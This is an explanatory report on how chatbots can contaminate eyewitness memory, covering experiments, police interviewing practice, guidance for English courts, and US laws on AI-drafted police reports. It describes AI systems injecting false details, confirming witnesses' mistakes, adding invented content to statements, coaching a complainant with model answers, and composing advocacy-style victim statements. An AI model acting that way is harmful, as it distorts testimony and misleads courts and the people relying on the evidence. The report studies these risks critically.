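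Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, describes the method in more detail. Each group had 36 people, and the chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The articles were about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the United Kingdom. Immediately after the summary or conversation, participants answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the article, ten on key points from the article and five on the misinformation.

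*Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, an unsigned blog post about the study, reproduces one of the misleading replies. The chatbot mentioned rumours that government security grants for small shops were a pretext for surveillance, then asked what the participant thought about balancing security and privacy. Someone who answers that question is discussing the claim's implications and may not consider whether the article made the claim at all.

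People who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false points and remembered the fewest real ones. They were also less confident about the real points than people in the honest groups. In Chan's experiment, by contrast, confidence in true details was about the same in every group.

The misleading summary had a weaker effect. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write in their abstract that it increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was small enough to be random variation. The blog post puts the rate for the misleading chatbot at 2.92 times the control group's, but doesn't give either rate. Such a ratio can depend heavily on how many mistakes the control group makes, as the week-later results in Chan's experiment show.

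This is better evidence that conversation itself makes a difference than Chan's experiment is, because both the summary and the chatbot contained false information. It does not show why conversation makes a difference. People may spend longer on a conversation than on a summary, meet the same false claim more than once, or remember it better because they had to reply to it.

The honest chatbot did not mislead people in the same way, so talking to a chatbot about something doesn't always distort memory of it. But that chatbot was presenting facts from an article, and a chatbot talking to a witness normally has no such record of the event.

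The main limitation for courts is that the participants had not witnessed an event. They had to distinguish what they had read in an article from what they had read shortly afterwards in a summary or chat. Zindulka and colleagues explain that people work out where a memory came from using cues such as what they saw, where they were, how they felt and what they were thinking. When two sources leave similar cues, people rely more on how familiar something feels and are more likely to make mistakes.

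These participants had to distinguish an article from a chat, both of which were text on a screen. Witnesses to a real robbery may find it easier to distinguish what they saw from what a chatbot told them, though this advantage would be smaller for details they had barely noticed, such as the colour of a passing car.

### Statements written with an ordinary chatbot

In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to what a witness might do at home. They showed 28 people a 36-second security video of a confusing incident in a convenience store. A person in a helmet comes in, people fall to the floor, a yellow liquid spills and a bottle rolls away. No weapon is clearly visible. After 15 minutes, the participants wrote a witness statement, using GPT-4 however they liked.

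Thirteen people used standard GPT-4 with no special instructions. The other 15 used a version that the researchers had instructed to follow official guidance on questioning eyewitnesses. If someone mentioned a vehicle, this guided version could ask what colour it was but was supposed to avoid questions such as "Was the vehicle red?" An hour after writing their statements, everyone answered 50 factual questions about the video with "yes", "no" or "unsure".

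The two groups scored almost the same, averaging 24.23 out of 50 with the standard version and 24.20 with the guided one. With groups this small, the true difference could be around three questions in either direction, so the result doesn't show that the instructions are useless.

The scores also can't show whether either version helped or harmed memory, because nobody wrote a statement without GPT-4 or took a test before using it. Zhou and colleagues left out the earlier test because their pilot study suggested that it could affect memory. In the pilot, they also noticed that people's recall kept changing even without GPT-4, which is why a comparison group would have been useful in the main study.

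The researchers found that, on average, people judged the intruder more favourably with the guided version than with the standard one. The average scores were 10.00 and 8.15 respectively on three questions with a combined score from 3 to 21, where higher meant more favourable. The difference was just large enough to be statistically significant (p = 0.043). The other three measures of how people interpreted the incident showed no significant difference. Testing four measures makes it more likely that one will pass the usual threshold by chance, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

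In their abstract, Zhou and colleagues also report that people in the guided group had a better sense of how well they remembered the incident. In that group, people who felt they had understood the incident more clearly tended to score higher on the factual test, with a correlation of 0.55. The researchers found no such relationship in the standard group. However, a correlation can easily be significant in one group of 15 and not in another of 13 even when the two groups don't differ. The finding would be useful if it held up, but it is still tentative.

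### What the participants noticed

The interviews in Zhou's study are more informative than the scores. Some people submitted a statement that GPT-4 had written entirely. Others edited its draft, copied parts of it or wrote their own statement while looking at its suggestions. A few used it only to fix their language, and one of them pointed out that GPT-4 had not seen the video.

One person using the standard version noticed that it had added a voice to the draft, although the video was silent, and got it to correct the error. They thought it might have added other details too, but they did not remember the incident well enough to know what to correct.

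In Zhou and colleagues' interviews, people recognised additions such as sounds or a fire, but they were much less certain about added details close to the real content, such as the number of people or the colour of their clothes. They usually blamed their uncertainty on their own poor memory, not on the chatbot. The researchers did not count how many such details ended up in the final statements, so their study gives no rate of contamination.

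Some of the standard version's questions were suggestive too. One participant recalled being asked whether an accomplice had acted as a lookout for the intruder, and found such questions helpful because they drew attention to things the participant had ignored. The questions may have done that, but people can't easily tell whether a question has brought back a memory or given them an idea.

The guided version also had problems. One participant described changing "it is possible a person fell" to "a person wearing black pants fell" after its questions. The new sentence adds a detail and no longer sounds uncertain. The participant may have remembered the pants correctly, but an open question can still lead a witness to be more definite.

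Another participant in the guided group assumed they were right because the chatbot hadn't told them they were wrong. Not correcting an answer can therefore act as confirming feedback, even without praise.

### Replications and related experiments

No other research group seems to have repeated Chan's chatbot experiment. Research on the ordinary misinformation effect continues and offers methods that would suit a repeat. In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues ran an online replication of a 1978 experiment by Loftus and others, using a car accident made in the video game Grand Theft Auto and statements from a supposed fellow witness. Researchers could give half the participants the same statements from a chatbot to see whether the source matters.

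In a related study, *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and tested how an AI-generated police report affected their memory of it. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, found that using a neutral chatbot to take witnesses' initial accounts can help them remember.

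Pictures may carry a similar risk, because many chatbots can now edit photographs. The MIT Media Lab describes an experiment in which 200 people looked at a set of images and later saw the same images, AI-edited versions or AI-generated videos. Videos made from edited images led to about twice as many false recollections as the unedited images did. A witness who asks a chatbot to sharpen a blurred photograph of the scene could remember a detail the program added.

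### How large the effect of an ordinary conversation might be

How often an ordinary conversation with a chatbot contaminates a witness's account depends on how often the chatbot introduces a false detail or confirms a witness's mistake, and how often the witness then reports that error as a memory.

In Chan's experiment, the scripted chatbot, which gave no feedback, raised reports of the average false detail by 16 percentage points above the control group immediately and by 8 points after a week, although the later increase was not statistically significant. With the generative chatbot's feedback, the increases were 26 and 16 points. These results suggest that if a chatbot presupposed one false detail about a briefly seen event, perhaps 8 to 26 more witnesses in a hundred would report that detail than if it had never come up.

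No study has measured how often chatbots introduce false details in conversations with real witnesses. Chan and colleagues put five false details into every interview, so their results don't show how often a chatbot would produce one when a witness asks for help with a statement. The rate probably varies a great deal with the request. A chatbot seems more likely to make up details about the event when asked to turn three vague sentences into a full statement than when asked where to sit in court, which it can answer without mentioning the event.

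The number of witnesses affected depends heavily on this missing figure. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in five introduces a single false detail and that the 16-point increase applies. About three witnesses in a hundred would then report a false detail because of the chatbot. If every conversation introduced one, 16 in a hundred would.

The 16-point increase might be wrong for real witnesses. It could be too high, because an ordinary chatbot isn't presented as a police system with access to records, and because being present at a robbery may leave a stronger memory than watching a short silent video of one. It could also be too low, because Chan's participants had one conversation of 10 to 20 minutes, whereas a witness waiting for a trial may go over the same events with a chatbot many times. A witness may also accept a false detail more readily in a draft of their own statement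 than in a stranger's question.

These experiments used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are much older than the models available in late 2026. Newer models may invent fewer details, or details that are harder to notice, but which of these is true can't be determined from results on older models.

In a better experiment, researchers would stage an event in front of people and then randomly assign them to discuss it with an ordinary chatbot, discuss it with another person, or write about it alone. They could record a first account from only half of each group to see whether giving one affected memory. They could then search the conversations for every false detail, note who introduced it, and test the participants again months later. This would measure how often ordinary chatbots suggest false details and how often witnesses later report them.

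## Taking a first account and preparing a witness

A first account is the earliest recorded version of what a witness says happened. An interviewer should protect it by recording it soon after the event, starting with free recall and then asking open questions. The interviewer should record the witness's doubts in the witness's own words, then ask about other sources of information and finish with advice about chatbots.

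An early record is useful even if the witness's memory later changes, because a chatbot can't alter a recording that the police already hold. This mattered in the Court of Appeal case *R v FGD* (2026), where a complainant had used AI to prepare for cross-examination long after giving a recorded police interview.

### Recording an account early

Police in England and Wales have two ways to get a witness's account quickly. In an initial account interview, an officer at or near the scene asks a few questions, mainly to find out what the police need to do immediately. The Self-Administered Interview is longer and comes as a booklet that witnesses fill in themselves. The College of Policing, the professional body for the police, recommends it for incidents with many witnesses who could complete it at the scene.

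Bird, Wiener and Attard-Johnson (2024), in *The efficacy of the Self-Administered Interview in minimising the misinformation effect*, describe the five sections of the interview booklet. Witnesses first picture where they were and what they were thinking and feeling, and then write a full account of what happened. They then describe any offenders, using a diagram of a human figure, and sketch the scene. The final questions cover other witnesses, vehicles and viewing conditions such as the weather. The instructions are not to guess or get help from anyone else. A witness who fills in the booklet at home could now get that help from a chatbot, so the instructions should mention chatbots.

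*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Self-Administered Interview* (Horry, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) pooled experiments on the booklet, with between 722 and 977 participants for each measure. People who used it reported more correct details than people who gave a first account in another format, but also more incorrect ones, so their accounts were slightly less accurate overall. When people gave a second account, however, those who had completed the booklet were more detailed and more accurate than those who had not. The review also cites experiments in which the booklet produced a smaller gain in correct details after a delay of a day or more.

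The evidence is less clear on whether an early account protects a witness against false information they encounter afterwards. Gabbert, Hope and colleagues (2012), in *Protecting Against Misleading Post-event Information with a Self-Administered Interview*, showed people a filmed crime and had half of them complete the booklet straight away. After a delay, participants encountered misinformation, in a news report in one study and in misleading questions in the other. Those who had completed the booklet were significantly more resistant to it.

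Bird and colleagues found no such protection. They gave 141 people a misleading written account one to two weeks after showing them a filmed burglary, and neither the booklet nor ordinary written recall made people less susceptible to the misinformation. They tested memory with multiple-choice questions because, they argue, the open questions in much earlier research can miss false details that a witness has absorbed but doesn't volunteer. Early recall can even make people more suggestible, as in the experiments on retrieval-enhanced suggestibility. An interviewer should still take an early account, because it gives the court a record and usually helps the witness remember more, but should not assume that the witness can then safely discuss the event with a chatbot.

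### Free recall, then open questions

In free recall, witnesses say everything they remember without interruption or questions about particular details. The cognitive interview, developed by the psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman, includes two techniques that help with this, and the Self-Administered Interview borrows both. *The effect of response modality on witness statements* explains that in context reinstatement, witnesses mentally recreate the surroundings and their physical and emotional state at the time, and that the "report everything" instruction asks them to give every detail they can remember, even if it seems trivial.

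Both techniques prompt memory without naming anything that might have been at the scene. "What was he carrying?" gives a witness the idea that the man was carrying something, but "Picture where you were standing" does not. An interviewer could begin like this:

> Picture where you were and what you could see and hear. Then tell me everything you remember, in any order, even if it seems unimportant. Tell me only what you saw or heard yourself, even if you've read or heard something different since. Please don't guess, and if you're unsure about something, say so.

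The last sentence is there because asking for everything can increase errors. Horry and colleagues suggest that people using the booklet report more errors as well as more correct details because they become willing to include things they are less sure of. That is acceptable in a first account if the record shows which details they were less sure of.

The interviewer should next ask open questions that start from what the witness has already mentioned, such as "You mentioned a man by the door. What else do you remember about him?" If the interviewer has to raise something new, such as whether there was a vehicle, they should do so at the end, and the record should show who mentioned it first. A lawyer can then search the interview the same way as a chatbot conversation.

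Another reason not to start with a few narrow questions is that recalling some details may make related ones harder to remember later. Dando and Adam cite research that found this effect, though results with witnesses have been mixed. They also mention evidence that describing a face in words can sometimes make it harder to recognise in a lineup. An officer who expects to hold a lineup should consider this before pressing for more and more detail about a face.

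### Doubts and other sources

If a witness says "a dark jacket, I think", the statement should record those exact words. An audio or video recording is the safest way to preserve them, because an officer writing up notes can drop the "I think" as easily as a chatbot can. Greenspan's experiments suggest that the witness may not notice the change.

A general rating of confidence at the end of the interview is a poor substitute for recording doubts about individual details. In Dando and Adam's study, people's overall confidence in their accounts did not predict how accurate they were a week later. The study didn't test confidence in individual details, but a jury that hears the witness was unsure about the jacket at least knows which part of the account to treat with care.

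The interviewer should also avoid rewarding certainty, since confirming feedback works just as badly from a police officer as from a chatbot.

Once the witness has finished, the interviewer asks what else they have seen or heard about the event, including from other witnesses, news reports, social media and chatbots. The question should sound routine, because a witness who feels accused may leave something out. If they have come across other accounts, the interviewer can go back over the important details and ask "How do you know that?" about each one. This gives the witness a chance to separate what they saw from what they read or heard. It will not always work, because a witness with source confusion may sincerely say they saw a detail that came from another account.

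These questions come after the account so that the witness doesn't begin by repeating what a news report or chatbot told them. The record should include roughly when the witness used the chatbot and what they asked it to do, because asking it to improve a statement has very different implications for the evidence than asking where the court is.

### A chatbot that took first accounts

Dando and Adam tested whether a chatbot could take an initial account when no officer was available. They showed 90 people a one-minute film of two people robbing a corner shop. Within ten minutes, 30 participants answered questions from a chatbot called ChatCharlie and 30 from an interviewer in person. The other 30 gave no first account. A week later, a human interviewer questioned everyone, beginning with free recall. The table shows the averages from that later interview.

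| First account | Correct details | Errors | Confabulations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatCharlie | 56.7 | 6.6 | 0.9 | 88.9% |
| In person | 52.5 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 89.9% |
| None | 38.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 85.2% |

Here, an error means that the witness described a real detail wrongly, such as calling a brown jacket black, and a confabulation means that the witness reported something that was not in the film.

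Both groups that had given a first account remembered far more and were significantly more accurate than the group that had not. The ChatCharlie and human-interviewer groups did not differ significantly in correct details.

Dando and Adam report confabulations inconsistently. In their text, both groups that gave a first account made fewer confabulations than the group that didn't. In their table, the group first interviewed in person made the most. The table is probably right, because its averages produce the p-values given in the text, but for different pairs of groups. Either way the numbers are small, at fewer than two confabulations per interview.

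The later interviews also support starting with free recall. Across the three groups, average accuracy was between 86% and 93% in free recall, and between 71% and 84% in answers to the questions that followed. People may first mention what they remember best, so the questions did not necessarily cause the extra mistakes. Still, knowing which part of an interview a detail came from is useful.

ChatCharlie worked very differently from Chan's generative chatbot, which used false premises and false assurances. It asked a systematic series of open and closed questions based on the College of Policing's guidance and stored the answers. Dando and Adam do not describe it as commenting or elaborating on answers, and they suggest that an "AI version" might come later.

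The two experiments used different films and memory tests, so their results can't be compared directly. But their results, like the comparisons within each experiment, suggest that how a witness is questioned matters more than whether a machine asks the questions. ChatCharlie and the human interviewers produced similar amounts of correct recall from similar questions, and Chan's scripted chatbot misled people about as often as a survey with the same questions.

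The experiment does not justify letting witnesses give their first account to an ordinary chatbot, which can reply with details of its own. Dando and Adam also did not expose anyone to misinformation during the week, so they did not test whether a first account protects a witness who later discusses the event with a chatbot.

### What a warning can do

Warnings can reduce the harm from misinformation a witness has already met, as Blank and Launay found, but timing seems to be important.

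Wulff and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the first, a warning given soon after the misleading description, just before the final test, reduced the added suggestibility caused by an earlier test. In the second, the warning and the final test came a day later, and the warning no longer helped. Because both were delayed, the experiment doesn't show whether the late warning or the late test caused the difference. Either possibility is discouraging for the police, who will often meet a witness days after a chatbot conversation and need the evidence months after that.

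If a witness mentions a chatbot before the interview starts, the interviewer should warn them straight away rather than at the end. A short warning is enough. The interviewer can say that the chatbot wasn't there, that some of what it said may be wrong, and that the witness is free to disagree with it, then begin free recall as usual. The warning may help the witness, but the court can't assume that it has restored the original memory.

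Advice to stay away from chatbots has a different purpose, which is to stop the witness from meeting misinformation in the first place. No experiment seems to have tested whether witnesses follow such advice. It costs little, however, and it is most useful at the end of the first interview, when the longest wait is still ahead. An officer or lawyer could say:

> Please don't use a chatbot to go over what you saw, to write or improve your statement, or to practise answering questions about it. A chatbot wasn't there, and it can add a detail or tell you that you're right when you're not. Later you may honestly remember that detail as something you saw. This can happen even to people with good memories. If you've already used one, please tell me. Keep the conversation, because the court may need it, but don't read it again. If you remember something new, write it down yourself with the date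 and let me know. If you have questions about court, or the wait is getting hard, please call this number.

The warning gives a reason because an honest witness might take "don't use AI" on its own as a rule about cheating and think it doesn't apply to them. It does not promise that earlier use will have no consequences, since an officer can't know that. It also avoids threats because they might lead a frightened witness to delete the conversation. In an article on *R v FGD*, Bond Solon, a company that sells witness training, recommends that lawyers explain to witnesses that they may have to disclose records of their AI use. That advice follows from what happened in the case.

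### Official guidance

In that judgment, given in June 2026, the Court of Appeal said that all witnesses "should be firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare for giving evidence. It suggested that the National Police Chiefs' Council, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) and the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which makes the rules for criminal courts, consider how to regulate AI in criminal proceedings. By early December, none of the three appeared to have issued guidance for witnesses on using chatbots.

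The police have acted on a different problem, officers' own use of AI. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026) reported in June that forces in England and Wales had paused using AI in court statements over concerns about accuracy. *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI in court cases* (Thorne, 2026) describes the pause as covering some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work. The pause does not require officers to mention chatbots to witnesses.

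Civil courts are closer to having a rule. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, recommended in October that people declare the use of AI in preparing witness statements, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). But a declaration reveals a problem only after the witness has used the chatbot. Lawyers are also unsure what counts as AI "influencing" evidence. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that even routine preparation and research might count.

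Until official wording exists, police officers and lawyers will have to write their own. The Court of Appeal's advice is broader than the evidence on memory requires, because asking a chatbot who sits where in a courtroom is unlikely to change what a witness remembers. Referring witnesses to a person for answers to such questions is still sensible, because a conversation about court procedure can easily turn into one about the evidence, especially if the chatbot offers to help the witness practise.

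### What preparation may include

Witnesses are entitled to quite a lot of help. The CPS's *Speaking to Witnesses at Court*, updated in October 2024, sets out what prosecutors may explain. The table uses its rules, with some examples added.

| Subject | Familiarisation | Over the line |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Explaining the oath, who does what and the order of questions | Going through the witness's evidence in that order as a rehearsal |
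| Cross-examination | Explaining that the defence lawyer may suggest the witness is mistaken or lying | Predicting the specific questions or discussing how to answer them |
| The defence case | Stating its general nature, such as mistaken identification or self-defence | Discussing the facts behind it |
| Gaps in memory | Telling the witness that they can say "I don't remember" | Suggesting something that would fill the gap |
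| Earlier statements | Encouraging the witness to reread their own statement before going into court | Giving them an improved version to learn |
| Difficult questions | Explaining that they can ask a lawyer to repeat or rephrase a question | Supplying a more convincing way to put an answer |

Some of this help comes close to the evidence, so the CPS adds safeguards. When prosecutors explain the general nature of the defence, they must make clear that they are giving information, not asking for it, and should discourage the witness from responding. Someone takes a note of the meeting. If the witness says anything that could weaken the prosecution's case or help the defence, the prosecutor must disclose it.

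A chatbot conversation may leave an even fuller record, but nobody has to stop the witness from discussing the evidence. A witness who asks "What will the defence say?" could get either a general explanation of cross-examination or 20 likely questions with model answers, and may not know that only the general explanation is allowed.

Slaughter and May's *AI as witness coach* explains that witness training is prohibited in English civil cases as well as criminal ones, and that Bar Council guidance forbids barristers to rehearse questions with clients or coach them on the "right" answer. Professional familiarisation courses are allowed, and Dechert, another law firm, notes that guidance for barristers allows independent training on the basic requirements of giving evidence.

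Lawyers who use AI to prepare several witnesses face a further risk. QLS Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026), written for solicitors in Queensland, warns that an AI tool given several witnesses' accounts may make them more alike, because it is designed to produce coherent output. It may also use one witness's statement when drafting another's. Either way, one witness's account would influence another's even if the two had never spoken.

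### Why witnesses turn to chatbots

A witness who uses a chatbot to prepare may be trying to cope rather than cheat. In *R v FGD*, the complainant had given their first account years before the trial. The chatbot's document opened with a question about how they were and a request that they have someone with them, since going through that night in detail would be "genuinely hard". It then offered every question a defence lawyer might ask, with suggested answers. Those answers were coaching, but someone preparing alone for a rape trial could easily see them as support, like the kind words that came before.

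The CPS accepts that witnesses need to know what to expect. Its guidance says it is "unfair and unrealistic" to leave vulnerable witnesses to work out for themselves what cross-examination will involve. Yet for witnesses who are not vulnerable or intimidated, the guidance treats the day of the trial as the best time to explain some of this. During the long wait before then, these witnesses can put their questions to a chatbot at any hour, which they cannot do with a prosecutor.

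Even the trial date may be uncertain. Courts put some cases on a warned list, which means the trial could start at short notice at some point within a set period. In December 2025, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2025) discussed the advantages and disadvantages of these lists and the importance of adequate communication with witnesses.

Better support already exists for some people. The CPS offers a pre-trial meeting to every adult victim of rape or another serious sexual offence. Independent sexual violence and domestic violence advisers can support victims and pass information between them and the prosecutor. The Citizens Advice Witness Service arranges visits to the court before the trial and helps both prosecution and defence witnesses.

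A bystander who sees a robbery will usually not qualify for a specialist adviser or a meeting of that kind. The police could at least give such witnesses a named contact, regular updates even when nothing has changed, and a short written guide to what happens in court. The contact should be able to discuss the witness's worries without discussing the evidence.

A chatbot that explained only court procedure could answer witnesses' questions at night without discussing the event. It would need careful testing with distressed people, who may start describing what happened whatever the program asks. Instructions alone might not be enough, judging by the guided version of GPT-4 in Zhou's study. A safer design would use fixed, approved answers about procedure and pass everything else to a person.

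## Written statements and police reports drafted with a chatbot

A witness's spoken account usually reaches a court in writing, and a chatbot can now transcribe the speech, correct the language, reorganise the account or compose a new one. Each of these tasks is generally riskier than the one before, because it gives the program more room to depart from what the witness said.

Suppose a witness to a road accident says, "I looked up and there was a bang, and he was going maybe forty, I think." The versions below are invented to show how each task could change the evidence.

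| Task | Result | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing | "I looked up and there was a bang, and he was going forty." | An estimate has become a fact |
| Correcting the language | "As I looked up there was a bang, and he was travelling at approximately 40 mph." | A guess sounds like a measurement |
| Reorganising | "There was a bang and I looked up. He was going maybe forty, I think." | The witness now looked up after the bang, so may have missed the collision |
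| Composing | "I looked up and saw the van hit the cyclist at about 40 mph." | The witness now claims to have seen the collision, and the van and cyclist are new |

Transcription errors are the easiest to correct if someone keeps the recording, but they can still do harm. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reports concerns that social workers' use of these tools is damaging the integrity of written documents. A tool that tidies speech may remove "maybe" and "I think" along with "um".

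Using a chatbot to correct the language is also riskier than it sounds. A spellchecker marks one word at a time, but a chatbot asked to fix the grammar usually rewrites the whole passage and can change any part of it. A few people in Zhou's study used GPT-4 only to correct their language. It is safer to ask for a list of suggested corrections and accept or reject each one.

The reorganised version is the hardest to detect because it contains only the witness's own words, so a reader searching for added details would find none.

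### The witness's own words

In the civil courts of England and Wales, Practice Direction 32 requires a witness statement to be in the witness's own words if practicable. Practice Direction 57AC sets stricter rules for statements for trial in the Business and Property Courts, which hear mainly commercial cases. Lawyers may do most of the drafting, but they should avoid leading questions, and the content should not go beyond their record of what the witness told them. A lawyer who helps prepare the statement must also sign a certificate.

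These rules came before chatbots. The White Book, the standard guide to civil procedure, says there is no specific guidance on using generative AI for witness statements. It concludes that the rules seem to prevent AI from suggesting any of a statement's substance.

In February 2026, a Civil Justice Council working group proposed a clearer rule in *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*. A lawyer would declare in every trial statement that nobody had used AI to generate its content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence". AI transcription would be allowed. For statements used at earlier stages of a case, such as in a request for more time, a named lawyer would only need to take responsibility.

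The proposal was less clear about grammar. The working group listed grammar correction among the "administrative uses" that need no rule. But it also wrote that a lawyer who used AI to improve the grammar or phrasing of a witness's account would appear to go beyond what Practice Direction 57AC permits. The line is hard to draw because a lawyer could describe the change from "maybe forty, I think" to "approximately 40 mph" as either a correction or a change to the evidence.

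The working group also pointed out that statements prepared with AI could mislead unless lawyers had to keep notes or recordings of their interviews. Without those, nobody could compare the statement with what the witness had said.

### The responses and the final recommendation

Respondents mostly agreed that lawyers' existing duties were enough for documents such as written arguments, but disagreed about witness statements. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026) quotes the working group's summary, which mentions concerns that AI could "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence" in ways that are hard to see. The group accepted that many of these problems were not new, and that statements of truth, disclosure and cross-examination might already deal with them.

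The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers opposed requiring a declaration on AI in witness statements. According to Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements "would reduce efficiency"*, it argued that the rule would undo time savings AI had already brought. It also predicted that disputes about the declarations themselves would add cost and delay.

The final report, published in October, kept a declaration but changed what it covers. Witnesses of fact, who testify about what happened rather than give expert opinions, would declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. Legal Futures reports that the working group stressed its concern was with the result of using AI, not the use itself. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) adds that the declaration would not rule out any particular tool.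 The group also rejected a general requirement for lawyers to name the tools they had used, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*.

These are recommendations, and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee would have to turn them into rules. The change of wording is sensible in one respect, because AI is now built into so much office software that few people could truthfully say they had used none. But "influenced" is vague, and witnesses are poor judges of what has influenced them, as the lineup experiments showed.

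A declaration is therefore weak evidence that an account is uncontaminated. It may be useful mainly because a lawyer must first explain it to the witness, who might then mention a chatbot conversation that nobody had asked about.

### New South Wales and Singapore

According to the Civil Justice Council, the Supreme Court of New South Wales has a stricter rule in force, Practice Note SC Gen 23, which requires every affidavit or witness statement to say that AI was not used in generating its content. In exceptional cases, the court can let someone use AI to prepare a document attached to the statement, but only after they explain in detail what they intend to do.

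Singapore's courts are more permissive. Their guidance allows people to prepare court documents with AI without having to say so at the outset. It emphasises accuracy, and a court can ask someone who has used AI to declare that they followed the guidance.

A witness in New South Wales who let a chatbot write part of their statement has to admit it or make a false declaration. In Singapore, the same witness might not have to mention it unless the judge or the other side asked. The English proposal falls between the two, since it would allow the use of a chatbot but require a declaration about its effect.

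### Who loses from a strict rule

The best argument against strict rules is that some people need help with writing. A witness who left school early may write a statement that a judge finds hard to follow, and one who writes in a second language may choose a word with a meaning they didn't intend. People with lawyers already get this help. The Civil Justice Council's working group did not want to discourage unrepresented people from using AI to translate, because they may be unable to pay a translator. It recommended urgent work on guidance for people who represent themselves.

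Lawyers also draft flawed witness statements themselves, which a ban on chatbots would not prevent. In *JD Wetherspoon v Harris* (2013), a High Court judge criticised a witness statement that consisted largely of argument and commentary, and held that those parts were an abuse.

Unlike a chatbot, a lawyer who drafts a statement has professional duties to the court and can be asked to explain the draft. Cross-examination is not a sufficient safeguard, because a witness who has absorbed a detail from a draft is not lying.

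Most people who struggle with writing can get help without letting a chatbot compose their evidence. They can record a spoken account and have someone transcribe it. Plain or ungrammatical English is acceptable in evidence if the meaning is clear. If the meaning is unclear, the drafter can ask an open question rather than guess.

A witness who is more comfortable in another language should give the statement in that language. The English rules already require a translation of a foreign-language statement, and the translator must certify that the translation is accurate. The working group asked whether parties should also be able to use publicly available machine translation, as long as they named the tool so that the other side could check the result.

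Keeping the original matters because translation can add details to a statement. Turkish, for example, uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she". A program translating a Turkish statement about someone running away may choose "he", which identifies the runner as a man when the witness never said so. A Turkish speaker could spot the addition immediately, but only by reading the original.

### A statement written to make a judge weep

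*R v Gibson*, which the Court of Appeal decided in September 2026, is an extreme example of composing. Dolan and Hill (2026) explain in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* that a police officer uploaded the transcript of a victim's interview to the chatbot Microsoft Copilot and asked for a victim personal statement, which tells the sentencing judge how a crime has affected the victim. The officer asked for one that would put the offence in a higher category of harm, and for "the most tear-jerking" version possible, to make the judge weep.

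The resulting statement drew on what the victim had said, but the Court of Appeal thought it read like advocacy. The sentencing judge had noticed this too and had relied on only a few facts from it, including that the attacker wore a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her, both of which she had said in her interview. The Court of Appeal therefore found that the statement had not increased the sentence, and rejected this part of the appeal. But it called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and said that no one should ever rely on a statement prepared this way in a criminal case.

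The interview transcript made it possible to separate the facts the victim gave from the rhetoric the chatbot added. The instruction to Copilot was just as important because it showed what the officer had asked the program to achieve. Comparing the first draft with the final statement would not have revealed this.

### Officers who testify from an AI-drafted report

Police officers are witnesses too, and a report may be their main reminder of an incident when they testify months later. Some US police forces use programs that draft reports from body-camera audio. If an officer misses an error in the draft, the error becomes post-event information in a report with the officer's own name on it.

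In the experiment by Spearing and colleagues, 432 people read an accurate summary of an incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report about it. The report was accurate for some and contained misinformation for others. Everyone then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident.

The misinformation significantly impaired participants' memory and changed how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Officers probably identify with the police more than most people do, so they may be at greater risk from a faulty report than the average participant.

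The researchers also tested two safeguards and found that actively checking the report for errors and watching body-camera footage of the incident both reduced the harm. The safeguards were "largely effective" according to the journal abstract, but gave "partial protection" according to the team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026). Neither abstract gives effect sizes, so the safeguards are better treated as useful precautions than as proof that a checked report is reliable.

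An officer who was at an incident, unlike someone who has only read about it, can compare the report with what they saw and heard. But officers attend many similar incidents, and by the time of a trial they may rely more on the report than on memory.

Active checking can't help much with a detail the officer never took in. For that, the officer needs the footage.

Watching footage doesn't fully protect memory from errors in a report either. *In the misinformation age remember that your memories might be fake news*, published by CREST, a British centre for security research, describes an experiment in which people watched body-camera footage of an officer hitting an unarmed civilian with a baton. They also read the officer's report, which contained many errors. When later asked about the incident, they often gave answers that matched the report.

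*Law and (rec)order*, a study of memory and body cameras, describes earlier research in which eleven officers wrote statements after a use-of-force exercise, watched footage from cameras on their eyewear, and then amended their statements. The amended statements were more accurate but still contained some errors. The group was too small to support firm conclusions, and the officers saw the footage only 15 minutes after the exercise.

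Footage is also post-event information. A camera may record a knife that the officer did not see. If the officer used force, a court may need to know what the officer saw at the time, and a report that combines memory with footage can't show that.

An officer should write a short account from memory before watching the footage, then add any corrections separately and note their source. A program that drafts the report from the camera's audio reverses this order unless the officer has already made notes.

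### US laws on AI-drafted police reports

Two US states passed laws in 2025 on police reports drafted with AI. One of them, Utah's Senate Bill 180, requires a police report written wholly or partly with generative AI to contain a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they have checked it for accuracy.

California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, requires police to disclose on every page of a report if AI wrote all or part of it, and to name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are correct. The police must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report, along with a record of who used the program and any audio or video it worked from.

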